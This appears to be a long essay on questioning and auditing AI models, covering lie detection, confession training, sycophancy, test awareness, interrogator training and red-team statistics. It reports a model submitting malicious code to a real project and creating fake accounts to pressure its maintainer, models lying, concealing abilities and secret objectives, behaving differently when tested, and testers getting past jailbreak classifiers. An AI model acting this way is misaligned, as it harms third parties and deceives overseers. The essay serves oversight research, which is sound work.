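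A detective wants to know what a suspect did in the past, but the classifier was better at detecting whether a model was currently inclined to lie. Its scores closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next answers, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.96. It could raise a false alarm when a model had been told to lie but hadn't yet done so, and miss a lie when the model had since been told to be truthful.

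### Later lie detectors

Cooney and colleagues retested the method in 2026, training a new classifier for each model. When ordinary models lied on instruction, its median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared) was 0.85. On models trained to conceal a habit or belief, it was 0.50, no better than guessing. The AUC fell less, from 0.93 to 0.62, so the answers still contained some information, but the cut-off for calling an answer a lie no longer worked. Pacchiardi and colleagues had warned that different settings might need different cut-offs.

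Training a model to lie doesn't fully explain the failure, because the method also did poorly on models that were only instructed to keep the user's gender secret. It may have learned how models behave after giving a wrong answer to a quiz question, which is not much like denying knowledge.

The best detector in this test was another AI model that read the subject's written reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The idea of effort has some value here, because a model that plans a lie in writing leaves a record of the plan. But Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favoured a detector that reads reasoning. A model that didn't write down its plan would be harder to catch.

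In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used examples of lies to train models to detect them. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, these models barely beat untrained ones, and larger models given only instructions often did better. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that using a lie detector in training can make a model either honest or better at evading the detector, depending partly on how many lies the detector catches.

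The accuracy figures are reliable only if the lies were labelled correctly. Smith and colleagues point out that a model told to play a dishonest salesperson may be acting a part rather than trying to deceive anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes, in which case its false statement is a mistake, not a lie.

### One witness, many copies

Someone interrogating a model can erase the conversation and start again, whereas a detective can't make a suspect forget an interview. The interrogator can also return to any point in the conversation and try several questions from there. With enough control over the software, the interrogator can rewrite the model's earlier replies.

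Suppose a model with a hidden habit admits to it in 2% of fresh conversations, about as often as some of Sheshadri and colleagues' most secretive models did. After 150 conversations, there is a 95% chance of at least one admission. But if an innocent model falsely admits to the same habit 1% of the time, it has a 78% chance of doing so at least once. Getting at least one admission is therefore very weak evidence of the habit, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. The interrogator has to compare how often the two models admit to it. In 5,000 conversations, the model with the habit would admit to it about 100 times and the innocent model about 50 times, a difference that luck would hardly ever produce.

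Contradictions are also weaker evidence of lying in models than in people. If two copies of a model give different answers, one may be lying, or the model's answers may vary from run to run. The interrogator can check by asking harmless questions of similar difficulty the same number of times and comparing how often the answers differ.

Asking a fresh copy of a model about the first copy's answers can sometimes expose lies. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of research at Anthropic, reports that models trained to lie could still recognise their own lies when researchers asked about them separately, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.88. The fresh copy has the same habits as the first but no earlier lie to defend.

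Changing the format can also work. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied Chinese models that withhold or distort information on censored subjects, which is concealment that no researcher had planted. When DeepSeek-R1 continued a text instead of answering as a chatbot, the share of its responses containing lies fell from 37.6% to 5.6%, and it mentioned about four times as many of the relevant facts.

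### The wish to look innocent

The strategic use of evidence depends on guilty suspects avoiding incriminating details and innocent ones volunteering them. Models don't consistently do either. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes models that act embarrassed when caught cheating on a task and then cheat again, and argues that people in that position would typically become defensive or cover up. But *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites an earlier study in which OpenAI's o1 mostly denied its malicious actions when questioned.

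An interrogator can also describe a model's conduct to it as somebody else's. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a model on invented documents, then showed it examples of cheating for a higher score in training, first as its own work and then as another model's. In both cases the model judged the cheating more favourably than an ordinary Llama model did, so its leniency was not just self-defence.

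*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models gave more accurate answers but were no more honest, and that most leading models often lied when pressured to. For an interrogator, a model's accuracy on factual questions is therefore weak evidence that it will tell the truth under pressure.

### Teaching models to confess

If a model has no stable tendency to hide its wrongdoing, its developers may be able to train it to confess. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, correctly or incorrectly, and then truthfully said whether the answer was correct. They then gave it long tasks with secret instructions. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors, favour one much more expensive airline, and keep this preference confidential.

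Before the training, the model never admitted to having a secret objective. Afterwards it nearly always did, with an F1 score of 0.98. This score combines the share of secret objectives that the questioning revealed with the share of admissions that were true, and 1 is perfect. When the model had no secret objective, it claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. Further questions revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before the training.

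Li and colleagues learned the most from the model by starting with a multiple-choice question and gradually allowing freer answers. Asking "What is your secret objective?" led to more denials and refusals. The museum's investigator used the opposite order, starting with a free account. The orders may differ because a suspect's account gives the investigator something to check, while a model's first honest answer makes further honest answers more likely. Questions about harm worked worst, partly because booking an expensive flight isn't obviously harmful.

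The secret was in the model's instructions, though, where the model could read it. The training also didn't stop the model from carrying out its secret objectives. Questioning revealed what someone had told the model to do, whether or not the model had done it.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, studied the harder case of habits that come from training. They gave hundreds of models known habits and trained one small add-on that made all of them describe their own habits. In Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing games, an investigating agent with this add-on succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. On a rebuilt version of the model that the four human teams had investigated, the add-on brought out 16 of 52 planted behaviours, compared with two without it. But it never got the model to state the goal behind them.

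The add-on also produced false confessions. Two models that concealed their abilities reported something like this in 33.0% of responses, but similar models that did not conceal theirs also did so in 15.8%. The likelihood ratio is about 2.1, so one such report would raise the estimated probability that a model is concealing its abilities from 50% to about 68%.

People can produce equally ambiguous confessions. In *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005) accused students of helping someone on a problem they were supposed to solve alone. Under ordinary questioning, 46% of the guilty and 6% of the innocent confessed, so the guilty were nearly 8 times as likely to confess. When the interviewer played down the offence and also offered a deal, 87% of the guilty and 43% of the innocent confessed, so the guilty were only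 about twice as likely to do so. The added pressure produced more true confessions but made each one much weaker evidence of guilt. Innocent people under pressure may confess to end the interview, or even come to doubt their own memory. Training that rewards admissions may make a model produce them too readily, even though it has no interview to escape.

### Leading questions

A leading question suggests its own answer. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), which examines how people ask chatbots about their health, contrasts asking whether a particular drug will work for a condition with asking which drug would be best. The first wording invites a yes. Models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy, so interrogators who ask leading questions can easily get their own beliefs back.

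The setting affects this as much as the wording. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with the user's opinion 93% of the time on some topics when the prompt set up a casual chat between friends. It agreed 5% of the time with a neutral prompt and 2% of the time when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models were much more sycophantic when users did not phrase their message as a question, and more so when they wrote in the first person.

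But a yes is not always a sign of sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a study by Braun in which rewording questions to ask for agreement made models more inclined to say no, so it is safer to measure the bias than to assume one. An interrogator can do this by asking whether a claim is true and whether it is false, each in a fresh conversation. If the model says yes to both, its answers show a tendency to agree and don't help establish whether the claim is true.

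A famous leading question to a language model came from Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who published a conversation with the company's LaMDA model in June 2022. He told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA agreed and said it wanted everyone to understand that it was a person. Lemoine had taken sentience for granted and asked only whether LaMDA wanted more people to know about it, so LaMDA could have said no without denying that it was sentient.

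A more neutral interrogator might have asked, "What, if anything, is it like to be you?" and then put the opposite assumption to a fresh copy: "I assume you'd like people to know that you aren't sentient. Is that true?" If LaMDA had agreed with this too, its answer to Lemoine would have been worthless as evidence. Nitasha Tiku, a Washington Post reporter, came close to running this test by accident when she asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, and it said no. Lemoine said this was because she had never treated it like a person, so it had acted like the robot she wanted. If he was right, LaMDA may also have acted like a person with him because he wanted it to.

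Lemoine also combined several sessions and edited some of his own questions, though not LaMDA's replies, so readers can't always see what LaMDA was answering. Better-worded questions would have removed one source of error but would not have settled whether LaMDA was sentient. A model trained on human writing can claim or deny an inner life whether or not it has one, and nobody had a ground truth to check LaMDA's answers against.

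### What a model says and what it does

Even an honest answer to a neutral question may be a poor guide to how a model behaves. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

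AISI (2026) describes the worst case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though AISI says no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If this was an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

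Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by editing the summary the model used to continue its work. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Some copies of the model then continued the task, while a separate program simulated the results of their actions so that nothing reached the internet. The researchers asked other copies directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

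After about four additions telling it that the attack had a real victim, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But the copies working on the task kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. Most of them stopped only when the researchers also added a section that explicitly forbade the attack, and 3 of 25 still went ahead.

An interrogator who only questioned the model would have concluded that it understood the situation and could be trusted, while one who only watched it might have concluded that it did not know the maintainer was real. Interrogators therefore have to check a model's stated views and its conduct separately, preferably from the same starting point, as the researchers did here. Six of the seven models in this comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm. The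 size of this gap between statements and conduct depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

The model's explanations were not much help either. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants. A human who used such assistants would have the same file, so it barely helps distinguish the two. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it arose because training favoured completing tasks. But they had no details of the training, so their evidence for this cause is indirect.

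### Test awareness

Test awareness is a model's recognition that someone is evaluating it, and it can make the model look more dangerous or safer than it is. The model may attack more readily if it takes its victim to be simulated, or behave unusually well if it recognises that the test is about its own conduct.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran into both problems when they tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. However, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

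A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. If a model never attacks when it suspects a test, then:

observed attack rate = share of runs without suspicion × attack rate in those runs

Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of runs and never attacks in those runs. If it attacks in 1% of all runs, its attack rate without suspicion is 10%, ten times the measured rate. Looking only at the runs without suspicion would help, but the model may suspect a test without writing it down, and the scenarios that raise no suspicion may differ in other ways.

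A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave well. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, yet it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. It may have attacked because it thought nobody would be hurt, in which case it might be safer in real use. However, Mythos 5 also described its victim as simulated when the victim was real.

Another difficulty is that asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested may give it the idea. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified it as a test of alignment, though it had raised that possibility itself in only 2% of runs. Either it had suspected more than it wrote, or the question prompted it to work out the answer. Waiting until the task is over, as the researchers did, at least keeps the question from influencing the behavior being tested.

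## Can the skill be taught?

An interrogator may know that a model has no memory of last week and tends to agree with its users, and still ask it a leading question about last week. Police trainers have long struggled with this gap between knowing a technique and using it, and have tested ways to close it in controlled trials. Nobody seems to have published such a trial on training people to question AI systems. When Jones and Bergen's three-party Turing test appeared in May 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) suggested that future research could compare computer scientists with the general public, and train ordinary people over longer periods to recognise machine-written text. For now, most of the evidence comes from teaching people to interview other people.

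### Training police interviewers

One of the clearest successes is a 2006 trial in which Hartwig and colleagues tested training in the strategic use of evidence. Russano, Meissner and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Practitioner-Designed Science-Based Interviewing and Interrogation Course*, credit them with showing that people can learn this method and that it improves lie detection. Each of 82 police trainees interviewed a mock suspect who was either lying or telling the truth. Trainees who had learned the method were right 85.4% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the others. If each group had 41 people, those rates would mean 35 and 23 correct verdicts.

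Liars contradicted the evidence more when trained interviewers questioned them, and those interviewers used the contradictions in their verdicts. The training therefore improved both how they questioned suspects and how they interpreted the answers. But each trainee judged only one suspect, and the trial doesn't show whether trainees would still hold back evidence after a year on the job.

Russano and colleagues used real cases to evaluate a five-day course, designed mainly by a police officer, on building rapport, asking open questions, helping suspects remember, and disclosing evidence late and gradually. On the last day, trainees practised interviewing people about things those people had really done, and received intensive coaching. The researchers compared 82 suspect interviews from the six months before the course with 67 from three to nine months after it, all by the same 43 investigators.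 The people who scored the transcripts didn't know whether an interview took place before or after the course.

After the course, investigators did more to build a personal relationship with suspects and to help them remember, each by about 0.4 standard deviations. Their questioning and disclosure of evidence improved by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which was not statistically significant. They used accusatory tactics, such as shutting down denials, about as often as before, although the course discouraged them.

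The suspects did not become measurably more cooperative or more likely to confess. They cooperated more in interviews where investigators used more of the recommended techniques, and the researchers infer that the course helped indirectly. That may be so, but it is also easier to be friendly and ask open questions when a suspect is cooperative. The study also had no untrained comparison group, so other changes in the three police departments could explain some of the differences.

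One group of skills, including showing empathy and adapting to the suspect, hardly changed. Russano and colleagues suggest that these skills are more abstract and harder to score, and that the course had no exercise devoted to them. They conclude that each part of a course needs enough practice of its own.

### Why explanation is not enough

Interviewers often know the recommended techniques but don't use them, as Kask, Baugerud and Volbert (2024) point out in *Technological solutions helping to train specialists' interviewing skills*. One reason is that people misjudge what they are doing. For *Police officers' perceptions of a training course designed to enhance open-ended questions*, Zekiroski, Powell and Cashman (2024) collected comments from officers who had learned to ask questions that invite a story instead of a short answer. Some experienced detectives had thought they were already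 doing this, because they counted "where", "how" and "why" questions as open. A lecture in favour of open questions would not have changed their behaviour, since they would have already agreed with it.

Interviewing also demands a lot of attention. The interviewer has to listen to one answer while planning the next question and comparing both with what is already known. A technique that still takes conscious effort is easy to drop under this pressure.

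*Enhancing questioning skills through child avatar chatbot training with feedback* (Røed, Baugerud and colleagues, 2023) tested whether feedback helps. Thirty students each held four seven-minute interviews with a chatbot that played a six-year-old girl who might have suffered physical abuse. After the first interview, they all watched a 23-minute lecture on memory and questioning. Twelve also received automatic feedback, which showed how many open and closed questions they had asked and gave examples of each.

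| Interview | Average number of open questions, with feedback | Average number of open questions, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1, before the lecture | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2, after the lecture | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 4, one week later | 3.1 | 1.2 |

Students without feedback never did significantly better than in their first interview, despite the lecture and the extra practice. Those with feedback did, and their drop after a week was not statistically significant. But the groups were small, and according to the paper's description of the procedure, students first received feedback after the second interview, when the feedback group was already ahead. Some of the gap may therefore be due to differences between the students in each group. Neither group asked significantly fewer closed questions.

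The officers in Zekiroski and colleagues' study had much more practice. Their course took about 38 hours over 6 to 12 weeks and included six mock telephone interviews with immediate feedback. The person playing the witness gave three or four details in reply to an open question, one detail to a specific question, and only "yes" or "no" when the question allowed it, so trainees could tell from each answer what kind of question they had asked. An earlier evaluation of the same course found that open questions rose from 6–18% of the total to 70–76%, with little decline at least six months later. The officers thought they had learned most from the mock interviews and from classifying questions in transcripts, though they didn't always enjoy either.

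Those percentages come from mock interviews, and officers tend to ask fewer open questions in real ones. Still, Kask and colleagues describe a trial with 22 Estonian police investigators, whose use of recommended questions in real interviews with children rose by 29% after they practiced with simulated children and received feedback. But the same article cites research in which interviewers got worse again once the feedback stopped. The longer course may have had more lasting results because it spread the practice over weeks, but nobody compared the two approaches directly.

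Feedback can also do harm. Røed and colleagues cite a review of 131 studies of all kinds of tasks, in which feedback worsened performance in over a third of cases. An overall mark is of little use to trainees. A comment that identifies a particular question and suggests a better one is more useful, especially if they can try the new question straight away.

### Practising on artificial suspects

The study closest to interrogating AI systems used language models to train people to interview humans. In *Using large language model based AI suspects*, Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026) recruited 78 interviewers and 78 mock suspects in China, none of them professionals. They randomly assigned the interviewers to three groups of 26. The control group received no training. The second group spent about 20 minutes on the day learning the strategic use of evidence through texts and a video, and had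 to answer test questions correctly before continuing. The third group received the same instruction, then spent about 30 minutes interviewing two suspects played by GPT-3.5.

The artificial suspects, Simon and Charlie, had instructions to leave out or deny anything incriminating until the interviewer presented strong evidence, such as camera footage. Trainees typed their questions and heard the replies in a synthetic voice. After each interview, an experimenter revealed what the suspect had done and commented on the trainee's technique, for example by noting that the trainee had presented evidence too early.

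Each of the 78 interviewers then questioned a human suspect by video for up to ten minutes about a backpack of explosives at a railway station. Half of the suspects in each group were lying. The truthful ones had accidentally left a backpack there, so the evidence could make them look guilty too.

| | No training | Instruction | Instruction and exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 46.2% | 61.5% | 88.5% |
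| Liars recognised | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Truth-tellers recognised | 3 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Interviewers who began by asking for a free account | 13 of 26 | 23 of 26 | 25 of 26 |
| Average score for presenting evidence in stages | 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Average number of times liars contradicted the evidence | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The exercise group was clearly more accurate than the control group (p = 0.003). It also led the instruction group by 27 percentage points, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Li and colleagues call the advantage over instruction alone "not particularly robust". Each interviewer gave one verdict, so the lead amounts to 23 correct verdicts against 16. One more correct verdict in the instruction group would have raised the p-value to about 0.10. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from 1 to 53 percentage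 points, so the benefit of the exercise over instruction alone could be negligible or very large.

A larger sample would have made the estimate more precise, and the design leaves the cause of the improvement unclear. The exercise group trained for longer, so the extra time may have helped regardless of how they spent it. Li and colleagues reply that the unfamiliar exercise may have tired people, which would have hurt their performance. The group also received personal coaching, so the study can't separate the effect of the artificial suspects from that of the experimenter's comments. Because everyone took the test on the day of the training, nobody knows how long the benefit lasted.

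Instruction alone changed how people asked questions, at least for an hour or so. The exercise group presented evidence in stages no more often than the instruction group, and liars contradicted the evidence equally often with both groups. The exercise did not help people recognise liars either. The exercise group was more accurate than the instruction group only because it judged truthful suspects better, getting every one right.

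The exercise therefore seems to have improved how people interpreted answers, not how they asked questions. Li and colleagues suggest that trainees formed a picture of how liars behave from Simon and Charlie, who both lied, and noticed that the truthful suspects didn't fit it. This worked because the truthful suspects were almost completely open. A real innocent suspect may hide something embarrassing but unrelated to the crime, and interviewers with such a simple picture of liars might accuse the wrong person. A better exercise would include honest suspects, some of them evasive.

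The artificial suspects also did not always follow their script. In 32 test exchanges where Charlie should have admitted something because the evidence was strong, the model did so only 19 times. Newer models could probably follow such a script more closely, but a realistic suspect would also need to behave less predictably.

### Learning the wrong regularities

Practice with feedback can also produce a skill that works in only one situation. Blair, Levine and Vasquez (2015), in *Producing deception detection expertise*, showed 19 graduate students six sets of videos over eight weeks and revealed after each video whether the speaker had lied. In the first five sets, people said whether they had cheated on an exam, and the students' accuracy rose from about 69% to about 89%. Accuracy fell to 46% in the sixth set, where people said whether they had committed a mock robbery.

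The students may have learned only how people lie about cheating on that particular exam. But with so few students and no untrained group for comparison, we can't rule out that the robbery videos were harder and the earlier sets had become easier. A trial needs both a comparison group and unfamiliar test material to tell these explanations apart.

A similar question arises with machine-written text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts and asked them which text in each pair was written by a person and which by GPT-4o. Randomly chosen participants learned after each pair whether they had been right, while the others found out only at the end. Nobody explained what to look for. The group with immediate feedback became more accurate and better at judging its own accuracy. The other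 group made the most mistakes when it felt most confident.

But feedback made no difference in an earlier experiment, *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022). Participants read 16 profiles one at a time, and half of those who read professional profiles found out after each rating whether they were right. Perhaps they needed to see a human and a machine text side by side to notice the differences, or the profiles contained too few reliable signs to learn. Milička and colleagues also cite an experiment with older models in which several kinds of brief training seemed to help, but only training with examples had a statistically significant effect.

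The Czech participants practised and took the test on texts that a single model had written from the same instructions. They may have learned to recognise patterns in GPT-4o's Czech, which would be of limited use against another model or a good persona prompt. They only read texts, so the experiment doesn't show whether feedback would have taught them to ask better questions.

### Feedback in the three tasks

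Eliciting is the easiest of the three tasks to practise, because a jailbreak attempt gets a reply within seconds. But the tester can't tell from a refusal which part of the message caused it or what to try next. Online communities offer some advice on this, and a coach could offer it more systematically by reviewing a series of attempts and pointing out, for instance, that the tester changed three things at once. Practice on a single model may also have the same effect as the cheating videos and leave the tester with tricks that fail on the next model.

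The instruction sheet that red-teamers receive at the start is the easiest form of training to provide. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that some instructions only ask for bad behaviour, while others define many categories of harm in detail. In their experiments with AI attackers, instructions that defined the harm led to fewer successful attacks, and very general or very specific descriptions of the risk worked better than descriptions in between. People may respond differently, but anyone comparing training methods should still give every group the same instruction sheet.

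Participants in the three-party Turing test were not told the right answers, which may help explain why the students among them did not measurably improve at identifying the AI. Outside the laboratory, people who suspect that a stranger online is a bot may never find out whether they were right.

A real audit may give the auditor no feedback, or feedback that is misleadingly one-sided. If an auditor reports a hidden behaviour, the developer will probably investigate and may find that it was a false alarm, but usually nobody checks when the auditor reports nothing. An auditor who hears about false alarms but never about missed problems may learn to raise fewer alarms, and so miss more problems.

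Auditors therefore need to practise on models whose hidden behaviours are already known, such as the 56 that Sheshadri and colleagues trained for *AuditBench*. These are the same kind of system that auditors face in a real audit, while police officers usually practise on role-players, who may not behave like real suspects. A trainee auditor can also rewind the conversation to before a poor question, ask a better one and compare the two replies. But planted behaviours may differ from those that arise by accident, so good scores in practice don't guarantee success in a real audit.

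### A trial of training for AI interrogators

A trial could recruit 300 people who use chatbots but have never tested AI systems for a living, and assign them at random to four groups of 75. To avoid the unequal training times in the study by Li and colleagues, everyone would spend two hours a week on the trial for six weeks:

- The control group would chat with AI models about whatever they liked.
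- The instruction group would study diagnostic questions, the ways models differ from human witnesses, and common mistakes, and take quizzes.
- The practice group would have shorter lessons and spend the remaining time identifying, eliciting and auditing, without learning the right answers.
- The feedback group would do the same lessons and exercises as the practice group, but get the right answer after each exercise and a comment on one or two specific questions.

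Comparing the last two groups would show what feedback adds to practice. Both groups would see the model's replies while eliciting, so the comparison there would mainly test the value of the comments.

The practice models would come from two developers. Some would have hidden behaviours and others none, so that trainees would also learn what a model without them looks like. A week after the training, everyone would take a test on these models and on models from two other developers, with hidden behaviours that had not come up in practice. Six months later, they would take another test that included models released since the training. The scorers would not know which group each person had been in.

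The number of participants determines how small a benefit the trial could detect. For a comparison of two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual threshold:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × standard deviation of scores × √(2 ÷ people per group)

Suppose 60 people in each group finish the trial, and each judges 40 witnesses. If their true accuracy averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, luck will widen the standard deviation of their scores to about 9 points. The trial could then detect a difference of about 5 points between the groups in identifying. It would be less sensitive in auditing, because nobody could complete 40 audits in a reasonable time.

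The test should also measure asking and reading separately. Every participant would judge a set of finished conversations, and untrained readers would judge the conversations that participants had conducted. Training might make participants better at judging the finished conversations without helping the untrained readers judge the trained groups' conversations any more accurately than the control group's. That result would mean that training had improved participants' judgement but not their questions, as the exercise with Simon and Charlie seems to have done.

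If the instruction group did as well as the feedback group six months later, a good manual with quizzes would be enough. If the feedback group was ahead only on familiar models, interrogators would need new practice whenever an important model came out. If its lead on unfamiliar models disappeared within six months, interrogators would need regular refresher sessions.

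## What this means for evaluations and for staffing oversight

Nobody has yet run such a trial, so companies that test AI systems hire interrogators without knowing how good they are. This matters most when the interrogators find nothing. A clean result may mean the model is sound, but it may also mean they asked the wrong questions, ran out of time, or had a manager who wanted the product released.

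### What 300 clean attempts show

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get a pharmacy's chatbot to recommend more than the maximum dose of a painkiller, and it never does. If the chatbot fails in a share p of such attempts, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of no failures in 300 attempts = (1 − p)^300

With p at 1%, this chance is about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make a clean result less likely. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean attempts gives nearly the same limit, so lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean attempts. If 20,000 customers a day had conversations like the test attempts, the chatbot could still give up to 200 of them dangerous advice.

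The limit applies only to attempts like those the testers made. Perhaps they all asked for the maximum dose directly, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice only 0.1% of the time then. It may do so 10% of the time when a customer describes a bad night over several messages and then asks whether one more tablet would hurt. There would be a 74% chance that none of the 300 direct attempts produced dangerous advice. But a customer who had seven of the longer conversations would have a 52% chance of getting it at least once.

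The attempts may not be independent either. If ten testers each reword one message 30 times, and the rewording makes no difference, they have effectively made only ten attempts, and the limit rises from 1% to 26%. The limit also rises if the people who read the replies misjudge them. If they recognise only 70% of the dangerous ones, a limit of 1% on the failures they would notice becomes 1.4% on all failures.

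### What a report can disclose

Anthropic published unusually full details of the testers in one such evaluation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous information about weapons. The researchers tested whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets past the safeguards on nearly every forbidden question. They set ten such questions and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many the tester got the model to answer.

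From 800 applications, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, chosen for their available time, experience and ethical judgement. Most said they had tried to jailbreak models before, and some said they hunted for software flaws full-time. But only about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the safeguards blocked them at least three times. From usage logs and a survey, the researchers estimated that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. That is about 26 hours per active person, though the researchers warn that testers may have overstated their hours in the survey.

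The testers submitted 113 reports and earned $95,000 in total. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. When the researchers required a similar level of detail, no tester got more than six answers, even across all their reports.

With this information, readers can estimate the success rate themselves. None of the 183 active testers found a universal jailbreak. If each tester counts as one attempt, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.6% of similar people, or 16 in 1,000, would find one with similar effort. Someone who knew only that Anthropic had invited 405 people would have put the limit at 0.7%, less than half as high.

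Other details affect how far the result applies elsewhere. The system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so a version that customers would tolerate might be easier to break. Testers also earned the reward for a question once they had half the detail, which gave them little reason to look for a stronger attack. On the other hand, they had help that an ordinary attacker would not get. They knew how the system worked, and for most of the programme they could revise a report after learning which answers had passed.

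The information about experience is the weakest part because the testers reported it themselves. It would have been more useful to know how they did against a system with a known weakness. The test accidentally included one, a software error that let testers receive a little more text after the safeguards had flagged an answer. One report that had looked like a universal jailbreak turned out to depend on this error, so at least one tester could exploit a real flaw, but one flaw isn't enough to estimate what share of flaws the group would find.

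An evaluation that reports a clean result should include at least:

- how many people actually took part, and how unevenly they shared the work
- their experience with AI models, the subject and the languages they tested
- the hours they spent, the number of attempts, and how many of those attempts were really different
- their tools and access, and which parts of the work they left to software
- who paid them, what earned a reward, and who could stop the test or edit the findings
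- what counted as a failure, who judged it, and how often the judges agreed
- how many known faults the same people found under the same conditions, and how often they raised false alarms
- which leads they had no time to follow

The report also has to state which claim the evaluation was designed to examine, as OpenAI recommends. CSET gives the example of a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If the bank gives them lockpicks, it learns about its locks, but not whether a smooth talker could persuade an employee to open the door.

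### Planting known faults

The trial in the last section would measure individual trainees, but an organisation can use the same idea to calibrate a whole team. Before the real evaluation, somebody outside the team prepares altered versions of the model. One version might favour a brand, and another might stop giving safety warnings in long conversations. The testers examine these alongside several unaltered versions, with the same tools, access and time per model they will have in the real evaluation. They don't know how many versions are altered.

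Suppose the team finds 12 of 20 planted faults, a detection rate of 60%. With only 20 faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. Suppose also that the developer saw a 20% chance of a serious hidden fault in the real model before the evaluation. If the team never raises false alarms and finds nothing, then:

probability of a fault after a clean result = 0.2 × (1 − detection rate) ÷ (0.2 × (1 − detection rate) + 0.8)

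If a team that detects 60% of planted faults finds no hidden behaviour, the probability that the model has some falls from 20% to 9%. It would fall to about 1% for a team that detects 95%, but only to 18% for a team that detects 10%. All three teams might report that they found no hidden behaviour, but a developer would learn almost nothing from the third team's report.

A team can also use its detection rate to estimate how many faults it has missed. If it usually finds 60% of planted faults and discovers six faults in the real model, there are probably about ten in total, so about four remain. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. The agent in Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing games found some planted behaviours much more easily than others, so an organisation should plant faults in several ways and expect the measured detection rate to be somewhat too high.

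Two teams working separately can make a similar estimate without any planted faults. Suppose one team finds ten faults and the other finds eight, four of which the first team also found. The second team found 40% of the first team's faults, so its eight are probably about 40% of the total, which puts the total at about 20. Together the teams found 14, leaving about six. But if both teams rely on the same popular methods, they will find many of the same faults and underestimate how many remain, so the teams should have different backgrounds.

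### Four ways to staff a team

A hospital that wants to test an AI assistant for patients might be able to afford six interrogators for a month. Whom it should hire depends on what makes an interrogator skilled.

If skill lies in asking diagnostic questions, the hospital should hire trained interviewers. They would know not to suggest an answer, and would get the assistant's account of a patient's record before mentioning an entry that contradicts it. They would need some instruction first, because a model's memory and motives differ from a human suspect's.

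If inside knowledge matters most, the hospital should hire nurses, pharmacists and speakers of its patients' languages, along with someone who knows how models behave. A nurse may notice that a calm, well-written answer would send a patient home with a serious infection. But subject experts may not know how people use a chatbot. One team that Ren and colleagues interviewed had asked psychologists to help with an AI therapy tool. The psychologists' questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI system sent them.

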